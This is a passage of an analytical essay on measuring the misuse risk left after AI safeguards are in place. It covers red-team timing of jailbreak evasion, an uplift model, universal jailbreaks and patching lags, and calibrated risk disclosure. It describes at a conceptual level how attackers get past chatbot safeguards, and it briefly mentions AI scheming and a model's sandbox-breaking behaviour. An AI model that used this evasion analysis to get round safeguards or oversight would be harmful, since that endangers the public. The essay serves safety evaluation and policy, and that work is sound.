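$$\text{reduction in the world's risk} = \text{reduction in the developer's risk} \times (1 - vg)$$

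Suppose that a screen stops nine of ten attempts, each of which would have had the same chance of success. The developer's own risk falls by 90% in every row of this invented example:

| Blocked misusers who switch | Chance of success there, relative to the first model | Fall in the world's risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| One third | 80% | 66% |
| All | 10% | 81% |
| All | 80% | 18% |
| All | 100% | none |

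If all the misusers switch to an equally useful model, the screen protects the developer's reputation but saves no lives. The overall risk could even rise if they would have been easier to catch on the service they left.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest case. No company can see the user's conversations or close their account, and a skilled user can remove the safeguards. A screen on a hosted model therefore prevents the most harm when that model is far more capable than anything available for download. As open-weight models catch up, $g$ rises towards 1, and the screen comes to only delay people who would switch to one of them.

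Even safeguards that users can remove may deter some misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the benefits and harms of releasing open-weight models, assumes that default safeguards stop some opportunistic users, who lack the skill or patience to remove them, but also slow down defenders. Other things being equal, the safeguards are worthwhile if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they delay.

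In the same model, the effect of release depends heavily on how quickly attackers and defenders find substitutes. In one numerical case, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5 over the same period. Release then adds $e^{-0.2}$, or 0.82, to the attackers' capability and $e^{-1.5}$, or 0.22, to the defenders', so attackers gain 3.7 times as much. Withholding an AI model would mainly delay attackers at these rates, but it would mainly delay defenders if the rates were swapped.

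A person who leaves a guarded chatbot for an open-weight model may still need to buy DNA, and a seller's screen can catch them whichever model gave the advice. Alexanian argues in the podcast that biological threats can do no harm until somebody physically makes them, which gives screeners a chance to intervene. But some sellers don't screen at all, as Ticong notes, so a plotter may be able to avoid the check by buying from one of them.

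## A safety case that counts the attacker's time

A blocked attacker can keep looking for a way past the safeguards, so the miss rate for a whole attempt depends on how long the person persists. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and colleagues replace the miss rate with the time someone must spend working on the safeguards before the AI system answers their dangerous requests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Theirs is for a hypothetical developer whose chatbot could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer must show that with safeguards, the harm the chatbot adds in an average year stays below a threshold.

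The threshold has to be a number, such as expected deaths a year, and developers don't always have one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no quantitative threshold for deployment safeguards in the Anthropic framework that includes ASL-3, a standard for models with dangerous capabilities.

### Timing the red team

Specialists in the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of an attack, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The developer keeps this set from the people who build the safeguards. Red teamers then try to get the guarded system to fulfil the requests, in any order and with any wording. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded system's answer). Each red teamer's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. If someone finds a universal jailbreak after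 six weeks, the curve is flat until then and rises steeply afterwards. If someone needs a new trick for every request, it climbs slowly.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, because red teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies red teamers when it would have banned them, and the developer adds a penalty to their time for each ban. A second red team measures the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks, and experts adjust the result for illegal methods that the team can't use. In an invented example, a red teamer works for 100 hours and would have lost four accounts. If replacing each account takes 30 hours, the evasion time is 100 + (4 × 30) = 220 hours.

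Patching needs a similar adjustment, because a red teamer with a working jailbreak could get through the whole list of requests in an afternoon, before the daily patch. Experts in the hypothetical case judge that a novice could use at most three answers a day, so the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

The developer chooses the conditions to make evasion easier for the red team than for a novice. It hires skilled people, pays them for success, gives them no shares in the company and lets them pick the easiest requests. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses a related measure for AI agents, the chance that an attacker has found no jailbreak after trying a given number of strategies. Counting strategies makes automated tests easier to compare, but estimating risk requires knowing how many hours or days an attacker would have to spend.

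### The uplift model

To convert evasion time into risk, Clymer and colleagues compare a world with no AI assistant ($A_{\text{none}}$), one with an unguarded assistant ($A_{\text{pre}}$) and one with a guarded assistant ($A_{\text{post}}$). They use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a$ | Expected number of attempts a year |
| $D$ | Expected damage from a successful attempt |
| $T$, with density $f_T(t)$ | Time an attacker invests, which varies between attackers |
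| $p_{\text{none}}(t)$, $p_{\text{pre}}(t)$, $p_{\text{post}}(t)$ | Chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$ with no assistant, an unguarded one and a guarded one |
| $r$ | Number of dangerous requests fulfilled so far |
| $Q$ | Dangerous requests a novice makes per unit of time with the unguarded assistant |
| $E(r)$, with density $f_{E,r}$ | Total time spent evading safeguards to get $r$ requests fulfilled, which also varies |

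An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. A novice has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The expected harm in a year is then

$$R(A_{\text{none}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{none}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt, \qquad R(A_{\text{post}}) = aD\int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

and the uplift $U$, the harm that the guarded assistant adds, is

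$$U(A_{\text{post}}) = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}})$$

(The paper's formula for $R(A_{\text{none}})$ has the unguarded curve in it. By the paper's own definitions this must be a slip, since the world without an assistant needs the curve without one.)

Experts estimate $a$, $D$, $f_T$ and $p_{\text{none}}$, and they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities to estimate $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $Q$. The red team supplies $E(r)$, which gives the guarded curve:

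$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

An unguarded user who makes three requests a day takes 30 days to make 90 requests. If evading the safeguards adds 60 days to that, a guarded user has the same chance of success on day 90 as the unguarded user had on day 30.

### Ten attempts in an invented year

Suppose ten people a year make an attempt. Six of them invest one month, three invest three months and one invests a whole year. Getting past the safeguards takes two months, after which the assistant answers everything. The 12-month attacker therefore has ten months of unguarded use, which gives a 4.2% chance of success. All the figures are invented:

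| Time invested | Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 3 months | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 12 months | 1 | 1% | 5% | 4.2% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.045 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.073 successes a year and the guarded one adds 0.032, so the safeguards remove about 56% of the uplift. If a success kills 100,000 people, the guarded assistant still adds 3,200 expected deaths a year.

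All of the remaining uplift comes from the one attacker in ten who spends a year on the attempt. The safeguards use up all of the one-month attackers' time and leave the three-month attackers no better off than without AI. But they take up only a sixth of the 12-month attacker's time, and the chance of success falls only from 5% to 4.2%.

The next table varies the evasion time, with straight lines between the known points on the unguarded curve and a working month of 160 hours:

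| Evasion time | Successes added a year | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.073 | 0 |
| 5 hours | 0.072 | 1% |
| 1 month | 0.050 | 32% |
| 2 months | 0.032 | 56% |
| 6 months | 0.014 | 81% |
| 9 months | 0 | 100% |

Beyond nine months, the equation for the guarded curve would give the 12-month attacker a lower chance of success than with no assistant. That could happen to someone who wasted a year on failed jailbreaks, but an attacker can stop using the assistant. A cautious developer should therefore use whichever curve is higher at each point, as the table does for the three-month attackers.

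An average evasion time can make safeguards look better than they are. If half the attackers evade the safeguards immediately and the other half need four months, the average is two months, but the safeguards remove only 34% of the uplift, compared with 56% if every attacker needed two months. The extra delay for the slower half doesn't make up for the lack of delay for the faster half, because an attacker with a one-month plan can't lose more than a month. $E(r)$ therefore has to be a distribution, and the developer needs enough red teamers to see how much their times vary.

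The result also depends on whether the attacker has to evade the safeguards once or for every request. If each month of use required an extra month of evasion, the 12-month attacker would get six months of use and a 2.4% chance of success. The safeguards would then remove about 68% of the uplift, even though the one-month attackers would get some help. Safeguards that take time to evade on every request work better against persistent attackers, but a universal jailbreak removes the repeated delay.

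### How long evasion takes in real tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), where Kirk and two of his co-authors work, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The time its experts needed to find one rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. In a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, co-author Xander Davies says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful topics.

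If evasion took five hours, the safeguards in the invented example would remove only 1% of the uplift. Novices would probably need much longer than the institute's experts, and bans would slow them further. These models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer safeguards may take longer to break.

Anthropic's later bounty suggests a much longer time. Participants found one high-risk vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 11 months of full-time work, which is enough to remove all the uplift in the example. But this estimate rests on a single discovery, so its 95% interval extends down to one discovery per 310 hours, or about two months, which would remove only 56% of the uplift. The participants also shared the work, so nobody observed how long one person would take.

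The time it takes to evade one developer's safeguards may not delay an attacker who can use another company's model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) found that in July 2026 the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold from one frontier model to another.

### When a universal jailbreak appears

Evasion time can fall sharply after release, because many more people can then look for jailbreaks and share what they find. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team keep testing while the system is in use. Its members search social media and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. If an evaluation predicts that the risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

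To check whether a month is fast enough, the authors simulate a year in which attackers start at random times. On a chosen day, a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers already at work keep their progress and continue as fast as they would without safeguards. The authors run the simulation many times and record how the annual rate of harm changes. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still need time to use the answers. The one-month rule therefore leaves two months to spare.

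The same calculation for the invented ten attempts gives these yearly rates of success, by how long ago the jailbreak appeared:

| Time since the jailbreak | 1-month attackers | 3-month attackers | 12-month attacker | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just released | 0 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| 1 month | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| 2 months | 0.006 | 0.017 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| 3 months | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.042 | 0.078 |
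| 12 months | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.086 |

At first, only attackers with short plans contribute to the rise. A 12-month attacker who had already got past the safeguards gains nothing from the new jailbreak, so that group's rate doesn't start to rise until ten months later. If the threshold were 0.06 successes a year, the total would cross it after about 50 days. The lag therefore depends on how far below the threshold the developer starts and how many attackers plan to finish quickly.

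The one-month limit runs from the day an evaluation identifies the problem, which may be long after the jailbreak appeared. With a 50-day lag and a one-month response, the developer has 20 days to notice the jailbreak. Even the paper's three-month lag allows only two months. Anthropic's biology classifiers were off for contractors for eleven months, so a serious gap can last much longer. A red team that searches the internet should find a public jailbreak quickly, but not a private one. The developer can't take back answers that attackers have already saved.

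(The paper's pseudo-code appears to add the progress made before the jailbreak twice. That would make the risk rise too fast and the lag look too short, which is an error on the safe side, and the authors may have run different code for their plot.)

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) separates two kinds of spending that the response rule tends to combine. One is finding vulnerabilities before attackers do, which prevents break-ins. The other is faster repair, which in the paper's numerical experiments can shorten break-ins without making them less likely. Shorter break-ins, like short-lived bypasses, offer little protection against a plot that needs only an afternoon of answers. Clymer and colleagues accept this limit and leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

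Majumdar and Chavan also work out how long it takes to find and fix everything. Suppose there are $N$ possible attacks, each unfixed attack has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of discovery in every round of testing, and repairs work and last. The chance that any attack remains after $t$ rounds is then at most

$$N(1-\epsilon)^t$$

If there are 1,000 attacks and each has a 5% chance of being discovered in each weekly round (invented values), this guarantees a 95% chance of having fixed them all only after nearly four years. If the number of possible attacks keeps growing, for example because the model accepts longer conversations, the defender may eventually fix each one but always have others still open. A developer who relies on patching therefore has to plan for some attacks that work.

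### When attackers share a jailbreak

The uplift model assumes that attempts are independent. Correlation between attempts, like correlation between misusers who all use the same trick, doesn't change the expected number of successes, but it makes the worst year far worse.

The assumption causes a larger error through the evasion time. A red-team curve shows how long one person takes to get past the safeguards, but an attacker can also use a jailbreak someone else found. If a single searcher needs two months on average, with the same chance of success every day, 100 people searching separately will find the first jailbreak in about 14 hours on average. Most of them may be hobbyists with no wish to harm anyone. Once one of them posts it, the evasion time for everybody else is close to zero until the developer fixes it.

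Clymer and colleagues partly address this by letting the red team use whatever it finds online or can buy, so a public jailbreak shortens the measured times too. Their hypothetical developer also buys jailbreaks from black markets if the price falls to what a novice could conceivably pay. A developer could plausibly match what a novice with less than $30,000 could pay, since Anthropic already pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Buying jailbreaks doesn't stop someone who finds one from giving it to friends for free.

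### Novices only

The safety case also needs experts to confirm that the assistant can raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices along one particular route to harm. If it can also help trained biologists, the calculation doesn't include the risk from them.

Righetti's estimates give some support to focusing on novices. He considers a future AI system that raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus like influenza by ten percentage points, and that also helps plan an attack. On his central estimates, people with a doctorate in laboratory biology account for about 70% of the risk without this help, but only about a tenth of the increase (own arithmetic). AI adds more risk among less trained people because there are so many of them and they have more to learn. But these figures are for a system without safeguards. If safeguards stop most novices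 and few experts, experts will account for more than a tenth of the remaining increase.

The same estimates conflict with the assumption of a fixed number of attempts. Righetti expects such a system to double the rate at which people without a biology doctorate try to make a virus, presumably because more of them would think they could succeed. In the invented example, twenty attempts a year with the guarded assistant would produce 0.090 successes, slightly more than ten attempts with the unguarded one. Safeguards that deter people would have the opposite effect. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, attackers choose their effort after seeing the defences, so better defences can lead them to search less or not at all. The uplift model holds constant both the number of attempts and the time people invest, so it leaves out deterrence and encouragement.

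### Time and requests

Another assumption of the uplift model is that AI affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separately estimates how AI changes the effectiveness of attacks, their number and their targets. AI could also increase the damage from each success. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 50,000 a year if the system can also help people identify viruses capable of causing an epidemic. To include this effect, a developer would have to enter a higher $D$ for the world with the assistant than for the one without it, but the equations use the same $D$ for both.

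The model also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not safeguards are in place. A real attacker can skip a blocked question and look up the answer elsewhere, so the time the red team spends on the hardest requests may overstate the delay that safeguards cause. Letting red teamers choose the easiest requests first partly offsets this.

The final assumption is that attackers make a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more. This is reasonable when each question depends on the last laboratory result, but less so when someone finds a jailbreak, expects a patch by tomorrow and asks for a month's instructions tonight. At three requests a day, that is only 90 requests. Similarly, the minimum of two weeks per attempt may suit biology but would exclude many cyberattacks.

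Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. They call the model a toy with highly uncertain parameters, and they add that too much caution could burden companies with false warnings. In its summary of the work, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, UK AISI presents it as one possible method and expects developers to revise the assumptions as threats change.

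### Confidence in the whole argument

The safety case rests on about ten claims, for example that the requests are representative, that the red team is better than the novices and that the developer will act within a month. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is 60%. Raising that to 95% would require about 99.5% for each claim. Murray and colleagues point out this difficulty with quantified safety cases in general, and add that simple ways of combining the claims often assume independence without good reason. Without that assumption, the chance that all ten hold could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. If a claim failed, the risk might still be below the threshold, but the safety case would no longer have shown it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses a safety case about cyber misuse to examine how to get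 from confidence in individual claims to confidence in the main one.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object more broadly that AI safety cases mostly try to justify releasing a finished system, whereas those for aircraft or nuclear plants cover decisions from the start of design to the end of use. They warn of "paper safety", where a safety case merely approves what a company had already decided. The misuse case avoids part of this criticism because testing continues after release and can lead the developer to restrict access. But it starts from a model that is already dangerous, and doesn't address whether the developer should first have removed hazardous material from the training data, which might lower $p_{\text{pre}}$ for everyone, including a person with a perfect jailbreak.

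It can also be hard to tell whether a safety case influenced a decision. Google DeepMind wrote one arguing that a model was incapable of scheming (secretly working against its developers). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the reviewers couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case in deciding to release Gemini 2.5 or had intended it only as research.

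### Other ways to put a number on misuse

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a range for each factor in an attack, then draw values from those ranges thousands of times to get a distribution of total harm. The distribution shows how uncertain the result is, which a single figure like 56% does not. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) divides a biological attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, and produces a score meant to resemble expected casualties per incident. Because the score is per incident, a developer would still need to know how many incidents to expect in a year.

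A red team can measure evasion time, and a developer can measure it again after each change to the safeguards, so it does not have to be an expert's guess. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks that multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts and their chances of success teaches little, and would rather ask experts directly. That objection is fair when every factor is a guess.

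The uplift model could therefore supplement estimates that leave safeguards out. Righetti puts the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% without AI help and 1.0% with the kind of unguarded system he describes. That increase adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. If safeguards removed 56% of the increase, as in the invented example, about 5,300 of those deaths would remain. But his 90% interval for the risk with AI help runs from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80. By comparison, raising the share of the uplift that safeguards remove from a third to two thirds would only halve the remaining uplift.

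## How developers state the risk that remains, and how a calibrated estimate would look

Righetti stated his estimate as a probability with an interval. OpenAI and Anthropic have published miss rates and flag rates, but they describe the remaining risk mostly in words. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it acknowledged that someone might find a new universal jailbreak after launch. It considered this risk "sufficiently minimized" because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who asked for dangerous biology might be banned, and OpenAI expected to notice and fix any jailbreak that became public.

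OpenAI also listed four narrower risks. Experts disagree about which dual-use content is dangerous, so some of it may get through. A user might collect dangerous information in small, harmless-looking steps, which OpenAI rated a "low" risk. Blocked information might appear briefly in a summary of the agent's reasoning, which it rated a "limited" risk. A vetted customer might misuse trusted access, which it rated a "minimal" risk. A month later, for GPT-5, OpenAI dropped the reasoning summaries from the list and added the difficulty of telling whether a harmful API request comes from a developer or from one of the developer's users.

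The "low" rating was based on the novices' hour-long quizzes, which are weak evidence of what someone could piece together over weeks or months. OpenAI also claimed that, with the safeguards in place, users "cannot cause severe harm" by the routes it had studied. Taken literally, that claim puts the probability at zero, which is hard to reconcile with a list of remaining risks. OpenAI's longer internal report may contain a probability, but the company keeps it private, partly because the details could help attackers.

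Later statements are similar. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes experts' attempts to bypass the biology safeguards but doesn't give the number of attempts or successes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic published two *System Cards* that month, one for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and one for Claude Opus 5.5. Both cards' summaries place the models above Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known chemical or biological weapons, and below CB-2, which covers help with new ones.

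| Statement | Wording | Figures that accompany it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Miss rates on a hard test set |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Final safeguards blocked every verified severe biology jailbreak from the tests | None for biology |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6, 2026 | Safeguards meant "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks" | Miss rate of the monitor |
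| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" | Card has 95% intervals for jailbreak tests of the model alone |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Below CB-2, "with some uncertainty" | None in the summary |
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Below CB-2, with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.1 | None in the summary |

None of these statements includes a probability of catastrophe or an estimate of how many people attempt misuse.

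In both summaries, Anthropic adds that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in cybersecurity. This is also a negative result, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find such a jailbreak if one existed. Suppose there was a 50% chance that one existed, and that the search would find it 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm. LR− is then 0.3, and finding nothing lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 23%.

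According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and Anthropic describes its safeguards as equally robust. Both can be true if the requests it no longer blocks were false alarms. But if, for example, blocks fell from 500 to 300 per million requests and ten of the original 500 were real misuse, the new screen might still catch all ten or none of them. We would need each version's miss rate to know whether the safeguards are equally robust.

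Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the CB-2 threshold, but asks what result would have crossed it. In one test, graders estimated that the work teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. Without a threshold fixed in advance, nobody outside Anthropic can tell how close 15 days is to crossing it.

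Verbal grades also don't show how large a change is. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from "very low" to "low", which could mean an increase by a factor of two or a hundred. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier "very low" grade for the risk from models that automate research, and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported it (METR, 2026). If Anthropic had given a number, METR could have shown how far its own estimate differed.

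### What disclosure rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but they can express the result as a number, a score or a word such as "moderate". They send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and can leave sensitive details out of public summaries.

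California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law sets numerical thresholds for a catastrophe, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from one incident, but doesn't require developers to state the probability of one.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for stricter legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, and regulators who could block a model whose risks they consider unacceptable (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Regulators would find it hard to treat companies alike if one company described a risk as "low" and another described the same risk as "very low".

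### Who should supply the prior

Szolovits was responding to a 1999 presentation in which an intrusion detector reported "Certainty: 60", meaning that 60% of such alarms would be real attacks. He wanted the designer to publish the likelihood ratio instead and let the user supply the prior.

One of his reasons was that final probabilities from different sources are hard to combine. In his example, a radiologist reports an 80% chance of lung cancer and a 20% chance of valley fever, a fungal infection. A laboratory reports a 60% chance of lung cancer and a 40% chance of tuberculosis. The doctor can't merge these reports because each already includes an assumption about how common the diseases are. If both had reported likelihood ratios, the doctor could have multiplied them by a prior based on the patient's history.

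Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raises the same difficulty. Anthropic concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" and supports this with four claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Readers can't work out how these four grades lead to the conclusion, since each may already include the same prior. If Anthropic had reported likelihood ratios of, say, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, readers could multiply them to get about 0.02, provided the four lines of evidence were independent, and then apply their own prior.

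A developer following Szolovits's advice for misuse would publish the screen's error rates for each group of users and let others estimate the number of attempts. But intelligence agencies may have the best information about plots and keep it secret. The developer also operates the screen it designed, and only it has the traffic and account records, so it can't leave that estimate entirely to others.

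Published estimates of the prior in Righetti's sources range from 0.0004 to 2,000 serious attempts a year worldwide. If all of them took place on one service with a 10% miss rate, the expected number to get through would be between 0.00004 and 200 a year. A developer can address this disagreement by publishing its own prior, with reasons, alongside the results for several other priors. An agency with secret information can then put its own figure into the same formula.

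Szolovits also expected the ratio to stay the same regardless of how common attacks were. People who misuse a model adapt to screening, so a developer needs to record when it measured its miss rate and measure it again later.

### Checking forecasts against events

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events happen as often as the forecaster predicts. For example, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance should happen.

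Nobody can directly check whether estimates are calibrated for catastrophes that have not happened. Suppose one developer puts the annual chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%. A decade without a catastrophe has a probability of 99.0% under the first estimate and 90.4% under the second, so it favours the first by only 1.09 to 1. Favouring the first by 20 to 1 would take about 330 years without a catastrophe (own arithmetic).

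A developer can instead forecast the count of a related but more common event, such as the number of accounts that reviewers confirm were used for grave misuse each quarter. Anthropic published threat reports in March, August and November 2025 and in September 2026. Quarterly counts would be easier to compare than reports published at such uneven intervals. The developer also needs to define grave misuse in advance, precisely enough to decide whether doubtful cases count, such as the five biology cases in the September report.

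Developers could also forecast the time until the next bypass. Nineteen red teamers with biology doctorates spent about 380 hours attacking GPT-5 through the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one every 8.2 hours. OpenAI judged that only three of the reports contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked those. UK AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity, but a configuration problem then prevented it from verifying OpenAI's fixes. A forecast would therefore have to specify who is searching, for how long, and what counts as a bypass.

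A developer could also forecast how many misses an audit will find in traffic the classifier passed. OpenAI already makes similar estimates for a more common harm. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it had the model write new final answers to recent conversations and estimated that about 0.056% of turns would potentially break its harassment policy if no other safeguards were running. OpenAI calls the method experimental and warns of significant biases, but such a forecast can be compared with live traffic after release.

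Developers can influence all of these outcomes, for instance by investigating fewer accounts, so an outside body should define them and judge the results.

The *Brier score* is one way to grade such a forecast. Write $f$ for the probability a developer gave and $o$ for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is

$$(f-o)^2$$

and lower is better. Suppose a developer gives an 80% chance that someone will report a universal jailbreak within 90 days. If someone does, the score is $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$. If nobody does, it is 0.64. A forecast of 50% would score 0.25 either way.

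A single score is mostly luck, but over many forecasts the developer does best by giving its honest probability. If the true chance is $q$, the expected score is

$$q(1-f)^2 + (1-q)f^2$$

which is lowest when $f = q$. If the true chance were 60%, forecasts of 80% would average 0.28 and forecasts of 60% would average 0.24.

The Brier score hardly separates forecasts of very rare events. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 0.1% and 1% score 0.000001 and 0.0001. The *logarithmic score*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, penalizes overconfidence more. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 6.9 and 4.6. A forecast of 0% would get an infinite penalty, so a developer should avoid claiming that users "cannot" cause severe harm.

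A good record on bypasses and audits would be evidence that a developer understands its screen and the people who attack it. Laboratory trials like Active Site's study of novices are a better test of whether attackers could turn the answers into a working weapon.

### Mean and median

In the first section's invented example, the expected toll was 100 deaths a year but could have been anywhere from 1 to 10,000. If 100 is the median estimate, the true figure is as likely to be above it as below. The mean is much higher, because the true figure could be as much as 9,900 deaths above the median but at most 99 below it.

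Estimates made by multiplying several uncertain factors often follow a roughly *lognormal* distribution, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If that curve has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\frac{\text{mean}}{\text{median}} = e^{\sigma^2/2}$$

Suppose the 90% interval reaches a factor $k$ either side of the median. Each end of a 90% interval lies 1.645 standard deviations from the middle, so $\sigma = \ln k / 1.645$. For $k = 100$, $\sigma$ is 2.80 and the mean is $e^{3.92}$, or about 50, times the median:

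| Factor either side of the median | Mean divided by median |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 6,700 |

If 1 to 10,000 deaths a year is a 90% interval, the mean is about 5,000, which is 50 times the median. A developer who published only the median would greatly understate the expected harm.

About 88% of the mean comes from the 5% of the distribution above 10,000 deaths, where there is the least evidence. The mean also depends on the assumed lognormal shape, which can imply impossible results, such as a probability above 100%. A developer should publish the median, the mean and the interval together, and state the shape it assumed for the distribution.

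### A sample report

The one-page report below covers the service with 10 million accounts and ten misusers. All its figures are invented, and the ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Unit | One person's whole attempt at grave misuse, on one account |
| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2027 |
| Accounts | 10 million |
| Prior | 10 attempts a year (1 to 100), nine by novices and one by an expert |
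| Source of the prior | Confirmed cases, adjusted for undetected ones, and a survey of outside experts |
| Miss rate | Novices 4%, experts 64%, all attempts 10% (5% to 20%) |
| Source of the miss rate | Outside red team, November 2026 |
| False-positive rate and LR− | 0.1% of harmless accounts; LR− about 0.1 |
| Risk for one account that passed | 1 in 10 million |
| Attempts that pass, whole service | 1 (0.09 to 11) |
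| Chance that at least one passes | 63% (9% to over 99.9%) |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds because of the system, once it has passed | 1 in 1,000 (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) |
| Deaths from one success | 100,000, with no allowance for uncertainty |
| Expected deaths in the year | Median 100, mean 780 (4 to 2,800) |
| Assumptions | The screen covers all traffic; a flag ends the attempt; misusers pass independently; no universal jailbreak is in circulation |
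| Forecast to score | 80% chance that someone reports a universal jailbreak by 31 March |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, or earlier if a universal jailbreak appears or the model or screen changes |

The interval for deaths is narrower than 1 to 10,000 because that range multiplied the extremes of two estimates. If the errors in the number of attempts, the miss rate and the chance of success are independent and lognormal, they rarely all reach an extreme together. Their factors of 10, 2 and 10 then combine to

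$$e^{\sqrt{(\ln 10)^2 + (\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 10)^2}} \approx 28$$

If the errors tend to be in the same direction, the interval should be wider. Errors could line up this way if a more capable model both attracted more attempts and made each one more likely to succeed.

The table lists every input, so readers can replace any they dispute. Using Righetti's 2.6 attempts a year instead of ten lowers the chance that at least one passes from 63% to 23%, and lowers the median toll to 26.

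The report expires before the forecast period ends because a single bypass can make it wrong. If a universal jailbreak raised the miss rate to 90% for the whole year, nine attempts would get through and the median toll would be 900. Developers already revise documents like this. For example, OpenAI updated its Astra card on three days in the month it was published.

### The case against numbers

The most common objection to a numerical estimate is false precision. The 63% would appear in headlines without its interval, even though the prior behind it is largely guesswork. But a developer who writes "low" is relying on the same guess, and readers can't see how uncertain it is or which input caused the uncertainty.

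The reply is less convincing when the interval is very wide. Expected deaths in the sample report range from 4 to 2,800, so if a regulator's limit were 500, the report couldn't show whether the service exceeded it, and an honest developer would have to say so. The numbers would still help with narrower decisions, because halving the miss rate halves expected deaths for any number of attempts, if the other inputs stay the same.

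A developer might also adjust the inputs to its risk estimate until the result fell below the limit. Outside reviewers could look for this, and scoring the developer's forecasts against what happened would show if it was consistently too optimistic about bypasses.

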